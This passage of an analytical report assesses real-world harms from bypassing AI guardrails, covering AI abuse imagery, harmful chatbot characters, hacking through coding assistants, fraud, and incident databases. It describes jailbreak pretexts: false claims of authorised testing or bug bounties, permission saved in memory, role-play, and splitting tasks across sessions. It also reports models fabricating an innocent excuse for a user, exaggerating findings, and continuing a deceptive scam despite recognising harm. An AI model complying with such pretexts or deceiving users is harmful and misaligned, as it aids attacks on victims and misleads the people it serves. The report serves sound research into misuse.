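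Some of the victims are real children. The videos often include recognisable children, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), and offenders have retrained models on pictures of known survivors, one of whom is now in her twenties. Children also report fakes of themselves through Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images taken down. The foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes hundreds of reports of faked or manipulated pictures. The service received more of these reports in the first nine months or so of 2026 than in all of 2025. They are a better measure of harm than image totals because each one involves a real child, though many victims may never learn of the images or may be too ashamed to report them.

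The IWF calls open-source models (essentially the same as open-weight models) the "tool of choice" for offenders. Offenders on some dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services such as Grok's image generator, and some forums ban members who try to use them for this purpose. They say they fear that a company could keep records and identify them. The possibility of being caught, rather than the model's refusals, seems to deter these offenders.

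But these are cautious people who discuss their methods on hidden forums, and less careful offenders may use whatever is on their phones. CCDH estimated that Grok produced more than 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, nearly three times the IWF's total for 2025. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because CCDH included pictures of children in revealing clothing that may not meet the legal definition the IWF uses. CCDH's estimate still suggests that a mainstream chatbot with weak guardrails can quickly produce a great deal of sexualised material. The IWF's remark about open-source tools is its analysts' judgement, so it can't be used to work out what share of the material came from chatbots and what share from open-weight models.

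Criminal cases mostly involve tools that didn't need jailbreaking. In 2024, US federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of obscene images of children. The IWF also describes a 2023 case in Spain, in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps and 11 boys were identified as having made or shared the pictures. These apps are designed to undress people in photos, so they don't refuse such requests. A handful of cases can't establish what share of the abuse involves jailbreaking, but the Spanish case shows that the abuse now requires little technical skill.

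### Ten thousand chatbot characters

Text characters lead to harm less directly than images do, because the harm depends on how the conversation affects the user. On several websites, users write a description of a character and a language model generates its replies. *Character Flaws*, a 2025 study by the online network analysis company Graphika, looked for characters that sexualise minors, encourage eating disorders or self-harm, or promote violent extremism.

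The study's best-known figure, more than 10,000 chatbots, covers only sexualised minors. Graphika gave no comparable total for eating disorders and self-harm, and it found no more than 50 hateful or extremist characters on any one platform. The 10,000 figure is often misdescribed. For example, the AI Incident Database entry *At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots, Including Jailbroken Models, Allegedly Promote Eating Disorders* applies it to eating disorders, self-harm and sexualised minors together.

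Graphika's analysts searched five platforms for relevant terms and counted characters that were active on 31 January 2025. Nearly all the sexualised minor characters were on a single site for sharing character descriptions, which had 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 labelled as underage and capable of abusive scenarios. The other four platforms had just over 100 such characters, so the total reflects one permissive website much more than chatbots in general.

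Graphika's analysts relied on labels and did not talk to these characters. The models may not have produced everything the labels described, and some creators hid a character's age or used coded language, which a keyword search could miss. Several descriptions advertised that the character worked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and creators shared jailbreaks for such models. These descriptions don't prove that the commercial models complied. Some characters ran on open-weight models, and Graphika did not establish how many of the 10,000 characters ran on a jailbroken commercial model.

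Graphika's analysts tested some eating-disorder characters. One responded with enthusiasm when an analyst claimed to be fasting. This is alarming, but it is grade 1 evidence because the user was a researcher. Graphika worked from public content and studied communities instead of individuals, so it could not trace an injury to a character. The database lists people with eating disorders and teenagers among those allegedly harmed. Its only source is CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), which quotes a clinical psychologist's concerns about vulnerable teenagers but identifies nobody who was injured.

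That is not evidence that the characters are harmless. Someone who is starving herself may seek out a character that encourages it because she is already ill, and her doctor might never ask about chatbots. Finding out whether the character made her worse would require her medical history and her chats, which a search of public websites does not provide.

### Tracing an image to its tool

Grok's images were unusually easy to count because Grok's own account posted them. When someone makes an image in a private app and posts it anonymously, researchers may not know which company's product made it. The IWF says image files sometimes contain information about the model and software, but offenders can often remove it. The IWF also cannot see much of what people make offline or exchange through encrypted networks. Counts by tool will therefore overrepresent public chatbots, even if offline models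 produce more of the worst material.

A child who finds a fake nude of herself usually cannot tell which tool made it. Police can sometimes find out if they seize the creator's computer, and a company can search its own records, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139. Even when the tool is known, it may be unclear whether the user bypassed its guardrails. A Grok image from March 2026 may have come from a plain request that the filter missed or from a fifth attempt after four refusals. Fontana and colleagues analysed only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so their data would not include a user's earlier failed attempts in other conversations.

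## Attackers' chat logs and company reports on cybercrime and fraud

Cybercrime often leaves better records than image abuse because many hackers now work through AI coding assistants, which can run commands as well as suggest them. A single log can therefore contain both the false claim that got past the model's guardrails and the commands the model then ran on a victim's server.

### Logs that attackers left behind

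The most direct evidence is a study of attackers' chat logs published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Depending on the case, the researchers also recovered standing instructions, attack tools or stolen data. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found none of the elaborate disguises used in laboratory jailbreaks.

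Some users claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. Others said they were in a hacking competition or seeking a bug bounty, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A few saved a claim of permission in the assistant's memory, so it applied to every later conversation. These claims were pretexts if they were false. Another common jailbreak was splitting a project into pieces that each looked harmless.

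Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that he had hoped for more protection. But he acknowledged that the models' task is difficult because professional security testers make the same requests. A model can still ask for a contract or a link to the bug bounty programme, and in some of the logs it did. At times, the user only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty to get help.

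Cisco Talos did not publish the number of users, requests or refusals, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a bypass rate. Axios reports that the researchers found the material because the attackers had accidentally exposed it online, so the sample leaves out more careful attackers, who may have used subtler methods or their own models. It probably also leaves out people who gave up after one refusal, because they would have left little worth finding. Their absence would make guardrails look weaker than they are.

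### From a home network to 2,000 televisions

In one of the logs, a user built software for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many devices. According to Cisco Talos, the user first said they wanted to test protection they had developed for their home networks. After the user answered its questions about the target, the model wrote the software, which the user barely understood.

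The user then complained that some devices weren't connecting properly. The devices turned out to be Android televisions, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then began to object, and it kept objecting while the user insisted that the televisions were the user's own virtual machines, or simulated computers.

The log shows most of the steps from attempt to harm. The user made the request, used what looks like a pretext, got working software and connected devices to it. But the log shows no proven victim. The researchers identified no website that the user had attacked, and they say the user could potentially start making money from attacks.

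A stranger seemed to be controlling the televisions, so their owners may already have been victims, but nobody has identified the owners. It is also unclear whether the chatbot helped the user take control of the televisions, because Cisco Talos writes that the user seemed to control them "already", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes the user as "eventually" controlling them. The case is grade 2 on the four-grade scale unless somebody identifies a victim.

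Cisco Talos counts the model's objections as a failure because they came after it had supplied the basic tool. That is a little harsh, since this user could not repair the software without help and every refusal delayed them. A skilled programmer would have needed only the first version, so the late refusals would have made almost no difference.

### How skill affected the results

Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers' existing skill largely determined what they got from AI. Novices built working tools but could not improve them much, while experienced hackers built highly effective systems.

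A man with long experience in bulk email but little in programming had an AI assistant build a platform to check which of tens of millions of email addresses still worked. The platform sent people a fake notice about an account that many of them had probably never opened. The model first described the plan as "phishing-adjacent". After he replied that the recipients were his own former users, it reversed its assessment and even made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

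The pretext worked, but the platform was unreliable. According to Google's records, none of the messages passed a standard check of the sender's identity, and Gmail began to restrict them. The model spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced earlier. A successful bypass can therefore produce something only partly usable, even when the task is ordinary engineering.

### Cases with half the evidence missing

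The logs with the clearest harm often don't show a clear bypass. Cisco Talos describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI to turn public research on a known software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. The hacker had a list of 9,180 computers and output from 54 of them, about 0.6%. The researchers recovered the tools and standing instructions but no conversation, so whether the model ever refused is unknown.

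A Turkish-speaking hacker hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. As many as 582 were connected at once, and payment records confirm that the operation made money. The recovered chats show that the hacker used AI to help run servers, but they don't directly connect AI to the mining software.

In a third case, a Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused to continue. The hacker tried for a long time to persuade it, failed, and moved to an "uncensored" model that did the work. The hacker's AI agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users and prepared a withdrawal. Jailbreaking the first model would have saved time but might have added little else, because a substitute was available.

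The most complete record in the study concerns Hephaestus, a toolkit that divides an attack among more than a dozen AI agents. Each agent gets a small, neutrally worded task, and none is given the whole plan. Cisco Talos found that the toolkit's operators had broken into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign that the agents had refused. The case is grade 3 because it involves both a deliberate jailbreak and realised harm.

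### The Mexican government intrusion

The best-known grade 3 hacking case was in Mexico. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that an unknown person used Claude against government agencies for roughly a month from December 2025. The hacker told Claude to act as an elite hacker. Claude found weaknesses in government networks, wrote programs to exploit them and worked out how to automate the data theft. These findings come from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup.

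Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. The initial warning suggests a jailbreak rather than a simple guardrail failure. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which is good evidence that the hacker used Claude but doesn't confirm how much they stole.

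ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reports that hackers breached at least ten agencies, including a financial institution. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* lists the federal tax authority, the civil registry, some state governments and Monterrey's water utility among the victims, and reports that Claude found 20 security flaws used in the attack. According to OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, ChatGPT also helped at times.

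The hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records can't all belong to different living people. They may include companies, old entries and duplicates. The theft itself was a loss for the agencies, but any further harm to taxpayers depends on what the thief does with the data.

Public accounts rely heavily on Gambit for their claims about both the jailbreak and the scale of the theft, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1430* sensibly describes Claude as "reportedly jailbroken". Grade 4 would require good reason to think the hacker would have failed without the bypass. Finding 20 usable flaws in a month would be impressive for one person working alone, but hackers broke into poorly defended government networks long before chatbots existed.

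### The AI companies' own reports

Anthropic has published several reports on criminals and spies who used Claude. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* summarises the August 2025 report, which describes criminals using Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude chose which data to steal and read the victims' financial records to decide how much ransom to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). BrainAI Pro's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025) reports that the attacks took place within a month and that the ransom demands were for more than $500,000. These demands count as losses only if the victims paid, though any who refused would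 still have had to repair their systems.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers had claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and had split the attack into small tasks. Anthropic said Claude did most of the work but exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Several outside researchers complained that the report lacked the technical traces, such as network addresses, they needed to check it or look for the same attackers elsewhere.

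Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes such traces for several of its cases. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table combines the report's main hacking cases with the earlier ones.

| Case | Targets | Breached | Reported loss or demand | Kind of bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, reported August 2025 | At least 17 organisations | 17 | Stolen data; demands above $500,000 | False claim of authorised testing |
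| Suspected Chinese espionage, reported November 2025 | About 30 | A small number | No total published | False claim of defensive testing; split tasks |
| Mexican government | At least 10 agencies | At least 10 | 150 GB of data | Role-play, after a warning |
| Suspected Russian espionage | More than 20 | At least eight | Email; over 300,000 identity records from one authority | Not described |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | No total published | Several companies, and through them thousands of customers | Over a terabyte from one company | Stolen access keys |
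| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 | At least three | Student and citizen records | Not described |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies, and others | At least two | 26 GB from one victim; $1.5 to $2.5 million sought | Stolen access keys |
| French-speaking political hacker | 42 | At least 14 | 12 to 26 GB, including party members' records | Stolen access keys |

Dividing breaches by targets would not give a reliable success rate, because some "targets" only had their networks scanned. The losses are also hard to add up, because a small file of political opinions can do more harm than a gigabyte of video. The French-speaking hacker took about 140,000 records that included such opinions and built a site where visitors could search for a movement's supporters by name.

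### Stolen keys and ordinary requests

The political hacker, the extortionist and the ShinyHunters affiliates all used stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the owner's expense. A stolen key saves the thief money and makes the activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic reports that the political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

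Using a stolen key bypasses account monitoring but does not stop a model from refusing, so it isn't a jailbreak. Storm-2139, the group that Microsoft sued, also relied on other people's accounts. Anthropic says much less about how the hackers who used Claude got it to cooperate once they had access. They may have used pretexts like those in the Talos logs, or their requests may have looked like ordinary programming, giving Claude no obvious reason to refuse.

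In one Iranian case, a hacker built tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused about nine in ten direct, openly malicious requests, but its guardrails worked less consistently when the hacker split the work into small tasks across several sessions. This fits what Talos found in attackers' own logs, and it is more persuasive coming from Anthropic, which has every reason to present its guardrails favourably. The case is grade 2 because the hacker used Claude to develop and test the tools, not to run live attacks.

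Google described a similar pretext in November 2025. Its Gemini model had refused to help an attacker find weaknesses in a computer system, but it gave useful information once the attacker claimed to be in a hacking competition. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers were mainly using its models to speed up old methods and had not gained new abilities from the models.

### How far to trust the company reports

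A company sees only what happens on its own service. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) discusses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity, of which 67.3%, or about 560, used AI to write malware and other attack tools. Anthropic found the accounts through automated checks and investigations between March 2025 and March 2026. These figures count banned accounts rather than victims, and they exclude hackers who avoided detection.

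Anthropic also chose its most notable cases for the September report and acknowledges that they are not typical. Outsiders can check parts of some cases. For example, the suspected Russian spies attacked hotel guests through the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in its own report in July 2026. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the operation but does not confirm what Claude contributed.

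Anthropic's claims about how much AI helps attackers are harder to check. It argues that one person can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible given the speed of some attacks, including one that went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But no comparison group attempted the same attack without AI, so the claim is an expert judgement.

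The report concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but it also describes the political hacker's main way in as a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, which gave the hacker access to at least four sites. Most of the other methods were familiar, so the general conclusion is probably still fair.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Their guardrails may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of the nine months covered, partly because of the June dispute over a bypass. The hackers still did a lot of damage with weaker models.

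### Why hacking cases are better documented

More hacking cases than violence cases involve both a guardrail bypass and a victim. In the police files on violence, only the Tumbler Ridge shooting clearly had both. Much of this difference comes from how each kind of harm leaves evidence, so it does not mean that jailbreaks are more dangerous to computers than to people.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that models were performing sophisticated cyberattacks and not just giving advice about them. When a coding assistant carries out an attack, the AI company's records may contain the request, the commands and some of the stolen data. The victim often has its own records of the same intrusion, with times that investigators can match to the company's. Chat logs contain less evidence of a shooting, because a gunman who asks a chatbot about ammunition still has to buy it and fire the gun outside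 the chat.

More people also look for hacking cases than for other harms. Security companies earn money by finding attackers, and publishing a striking case is good advertising. No comparable industry searches the phones of people who have taken an overdose. A count of documented cases will therefore overstate the importance of hacking relative to other harms.

There is some record of how the hackers got the models to help in the Mexican intrusion and the Hephaestus campaigns. For the suspected Russian spies, there is detailed evidence of victims but no public account of a model refusing a request, so calling all of these jailbreak cases would overstate what investigators know.

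### Scams with and without a bypass

Scammers need a jailbreak less often, because a scam message can look like any other message. The largest example in Anthropic's September report is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio targeted people in the United States and advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, it used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters that talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person.

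The apps limited how much people could chat and charged them for more. There was about one real worker for every three fake profiles, and the workers took the video calls that Claude could not. Anthropic does not estimate how much the customers spent. Anyone who paid to talk to a person who did not exist lost money, but probably little compared with the life savings that some romance scams take.

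The studio didn't have to jailbreak Claude. Its instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. According to Anthropic, the deception wasn't visible from inside any one conversation. That slightly understates what was visible, because the instructions also told Claude never to reveal that it was automated. The guardrails failed in a few conversations where Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but carried on anyway, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

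The studio did bypass other guardrails, buying access through resellers to get around Anthropic's ban on users in China and replacing accounts as it lost them. Better checks on who was buying access might have stopped this scam, which better refusals would have done little to prevent.

Two schemes from Anthropic's August 2025 report also relied heavily on requests that look harmless. North Korean workers used Claude to get jobs at large American companies under false pretences, and a Telegram bot offered to write warm, convincing messages for romance scams, according to BrainAI Pro. Many honest people want help with a job application or a message to someone they like, so distinguishing fraud from honest use would require information about who was asking and who would receive the result.

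Other fraudsters did use a pretext. Cisco Talos describes a Russian-speaking man who built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. He saved a claim in the model's memory that all his targets were "pre-approved", along with an instruction not to question his intentions. This bypass probably helped him more with the scanning and password collection that supported the scam than with the chatbot's conversation, which any companion app could imitate. Talos focused on how he used AI and did not give a figure for his victims' losses.

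### The rise in attacks in late 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software packages that let a language model run an attack with little supervision. Many people build such packages for authorised security testing, but the NCSC said attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which made attacks faster and less expensive. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

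The NCSC did not quantify the rise. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were seeing a surge in newly discovered software flaws but not yet a matching increase in exploitation. Reports of the autumn attacks may have arrived late. Hackers who used to work by hand may also have switched to AI, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks as a whole.

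American warnings focused on one package, ARTEX. Greig (2026) explains in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that it can work with any large language model. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the FBI's alert of 13 November, links ARTEX to the theft of personal information from about 67,000 people through South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, attackers compromised a backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. These were attempts, so they should not be counted as breaches.

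On 5 December, the FBI issued a further warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did not name the agencies targeted, but CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

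### How much of the rise comes from bypasses

The best clue is the FBI's finding that attackers most often connect ARTEX to Chinese models, predominantly the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. According to Salina Post's reprint, the reasons are capability, low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Attackers can also connect Claude or GPT models, but these appear less popular.

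That phrase could describe either a bypass or a missing guardrail. If DeepSeek's models refuse an openly criminal request but accept the same request when it is presented as a security test, the attacker has used a pretext to bypass a guardrail. If the models would have helped anyway, there was no guardrail to bypass. ARTEX's developer presented the software as a tool for authorised testing, so it may supply the pretext without the attacker typing a false claim.

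An attacker using resold access may jailbreak the model or only bypass account monitoring, and the NCSC's warning does not distinguish between the two.

Neither agency has published how many attacks fall into each group, so the share of the rise that comes from bypasses is unknown. That share would also overstate how many attacks better guardrails could prevent, because some attackers would switch to open models. Suppose that 30 of every 100 attacks use a bypassed company model and the other 70 use open models with no guardrails. If companies made their guardrails perfect, and the attackers behind 24 of those 30 attacks switched to an open model that worked equally well, only six attacks would be prevented.

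How many attackers could switch to other models depends on how good the alternatives are. Lawfare calls open-weight models "extremely useful" for organising attacks. It cites a test in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, did nearly as well as leading American models on structured hacking tasks but less well at finding and exploiting flaws. Strong guardrails on the best models are therefore most likely to hold back attackers who need to find new flaws. They would have done less to stop the autumn attacks, which the NCSC found were exploiting familiar weaknesses. It judged that ordinary security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, whichever model the attacker used.

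## What incident databases and reporting laws record

Public incident databases cover AI harms of every kind from every company, whereas a company's reports cover only its own service and court files cover only harms that led to a case. But neither of the two main databases has a field for whether anyone bypassed a guardrail, which makes it hard to count how often a bypass has hurt someone. The two also define an incident differently, and one regularly counts researchers' jailbreaks as harm that has already happened.

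### A database with human editors

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project that began in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the database had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its numbering has since passed 1,780, according to its *Chatbot developers* page.

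Members of the public can submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, whose editors sort them into incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors treat a system as implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. This resembles the test for grade 4 on the four-grade scale, except that grade 4 compares the event with what would have happened if the guardrail had held. A death could therefore qualify as an incident in the database even if the chatbot would have given the same answer to a plain request.

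Editors add later articles about an event to its existing record, and they do not count a lawsuit or a regulator's ruling about it as a new incident. They can also treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, however many victims it has. The database also has a "variant" category for separate events that involve the same system as an existing incident and have similar causes and harm.

These rules prevent a heavily reported case from counting many times, but the resulting incidents vary greatly in size. The death of Adam Raine counts as one incident. Another single incident, listed on the AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page, covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of people a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence while using ChatGPT. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton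 and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is hard to avoid because a popular chatbot can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way. A database that tried to record every instance would need a quick way to group them.

The recorded date of an incident can also be the date it was made public. The AI Incident Database dates the suspected Chinese espionage campaign to 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published its findings, although Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September. A chart of incidents by month would therefore partly show when companies and newspapers published their reports.

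### Where a bypass would appear

Each record has fields for the title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved, plus an optional editor's note. The attacker can be listed as the deployer, because the term includes anyone who intentionally used the system. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors can think of incidents as misuse, failure or security problems, and they mention bypassed systems under security. These categories are aids to analysis that editors don't have to fill in.

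Some records also have a classification developed at MIT, which covers the type of risk, whether a human or an AI was the main cause, and whether the outcome was intentional. This does not identify bypasses either. For example, the AI Incident Database has a record of NBC News's jailbreak tests on OpenAI's models. The classification puts it under "Malicious Actors & Misuse" but lists the main cause as AI and the intent as unintentional, although reporters bypassed the guardrails on purpose.

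A bypass appears in an incident record only if an editor mentions it in the text. In the AI Incident Database, *Report 7041* is a news article attached to the Mexican government intrusion. The title of that incident describes Claude as jailbroken. The summary of Adam Raine's death mentions failed safeguards but not a bypass, although OpenAI's defence depends on the claim that there was one. A search of the summaries for "jailbreak" would find the first case but miss the second.

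The definition of near harm also excludes cases where a guardrail works. An event can qualify if somebody outside the AI system prevented the loss, such as a bank employee who stops a victim from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. A chatbot's refusal to write the scammer's script usually doesn't qualify, because the safeguard was built into the system. This is sensible for a database of harm, but it means nobody can use the database to work out what share of attempts succeed.

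Atherton and McGregor warn against using the database to estimate any rates. They describe it as a selective archive of public claims that probably overrepresents rich countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. A lack of records for a country or industry is not evidence that no incidents happened there.

Other collections serve narrower purposes. Paeth and colleagues mention a database of political deepfakes, another of lawsuits about AI, and the AIAAIC repository, which gathers similar public reports by a different method. The AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in AI systems, so a researcher's jailbreak fits better there than in a list of harms.

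### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had about 19,438 entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in late November 2026. This is roughly eleven times the number in the AI Incident Database, but the two databases count different things.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor's total includes both incidents and hazards. Of the 17 most recent fully explained entries in late November, the monitor labelled ten as hazards. These included a speech by the Pope about AI in warfare, a bank's forecast of job losses and the development of new military vehicles. One of the seven incidents covered more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea.

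The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated process. A news service collects about 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary and fills in fields such as the type of harm and who was affected, but no field records whether someone bypassed a chatbot's guardrails.

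The software checks for duplicates by comparing each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether they describe the same event. But the software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events by mistake. For example, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and the company filed its answer in November, so coverage of the answer could have produced a second entry. The lawsuit and the answer belong to one incident under the AI Incident Database's rules.

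The method the OECD described relied entirely on the news, although the OECD planned to add court rulings and let people submit incidents directly. Such a system misses any harm that the news doesn't cover, but almost certainly includes a jailbreak that five technology sites report.

### The Grok-4 entry

In July 2025, researchers at the security company NeuralTrust jailbroke xAI's Grok-4 two days after its launch. They obtained instructions for illegal activities, but nobody was reported hurt. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* still labels the test an incident.

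The entry's explanation is contradictory. It first describes the harm as "the potential for injury or harm to persons", which is close to the OECD's definition of a hazard, but ends with the claim that the jailbreak "demonstrates realized harm through the AI system's outputs". The entry names no victim and lists those affected only as "business" and "general public".

The label has some basis in the OECD's definition, which includes indirect harm and harm to communities. If dangerous text is itself a harm to the community, Grok-4 caused harm as soon as it answered. But it was researchers who obtained the text, and on this reading every safety test that elicited dangerous text would count as an incident. More testing would then increase the harm the monitor records, even if criminals' behaviour did not change.

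Taking the most common label among an entry's articles can correct an occasional error, but it did not help here because the model labelled all five articles as incidents, including one for which its explanation mentions only "potential harm". The AI Incident Database's current guide would normally exclude the same test, because it rules out security demonstrations that lead to neither harm nor near harm.

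The AI Incident Database has its own exceptions, such as *Incident 1149*. This record describes a journalist's test in which ChatGPT gave instructions for self-harm, and it lists "ChatGPT users" as the people harmed. It and the record on NBC's tests predate the current guide, published in October 2026. Atherton and McGregor apply the new rules mainly to new records and recommend planned clean-ups of old ones, so such entries may remain for some time.

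### Ten entries about jailbreaks and bypasses

Sorting ten entries by whether they name a victim shows how much the labels matter. Eight are from the OECD, including the Grok-4 entry, and two are from the AI Incident Database. They are examples rather than a representative sample. Most came from search results, and the espionage campaign was included because it was already well known, so entries with victims may be less common than this selection suggests.

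Six of the OECD's eight entries identify no victim, and most of these six describe research. *Researchers Expose Major Flaws in AI Chatbot Safety Guardrails* (2023) covers automated attacks by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. NeuralTrust appears again in *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), for a test of GPT-5. *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025) reports that an Italian laboratory disguised forbidden requests as poems and succeeded 62% of the time across 25 models. *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* reports researchers' warnings about what could happen "if exploited", but the entry's explanation describes the result as "a realized harm, not just a potential one".

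The last of the six is less clear. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended "offending accounts" but did not notify the authorities. The entry doesn't identify the users or anyone who was hurt. The users may all have been testers, but if any of them wanted a weapon, the case would be grade 2.

Neither entry from the AI Incident Database names an individual victim. One covers how easily people bypassed ChatGPT's filters in 2022 and lists "ChatGPT users" as harmed, although many of them were presumably the people bypassing the filters. The other covers 10,000 abusive chatbot characters and lists broad groups as harmed, such as people with eating disorders.

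The two remaining cases involve hacking. The OECD entry on Mexico lists government agencies as victims and includes the authorities' denial of a breach, but still presents the theft as established. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) describes around 30 targets by industry without naming them. The software also attached several articles about how Anthropic measures Claude's political bias, apparently because they appeared in the same week.

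Only one of the ten entries names a victim, and one more describes victims without naming them. All eight OECD entries are labeled "incident", so counting harm by that label would give eight cases instead of two. Both hacking cases also appear in the AI Incident Database, so adding the two databases together would count them twice.

### What studies of these collections found

Hoffmann examined how the harms in the AI Incident Database came about and identified six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. She then classified a random sample of 200 incidents by mechanism, and some had more than one.

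Eighty-nine of the 200 involved AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias. Many had nothing to do with chatbots. Her examples include wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and an algorithm that cut disabled people's hours of home care. A count of "AI incidents" is therefore a poor measure of harm from jailbreaks, even when every incident in it is a real harm.

In another 48 incidents, nearly a quarter of the sample, someone had apparently used AI to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether the system was built for that purpose. As with fake nudes, outsiders usually can't see which tool someone used, so the records don't show whether there was a guardrail to bypass. Even a confirmed case of misuse doesn't prove that someone bypassed a guardrail, because the user may have asked in plain words and received an answer.

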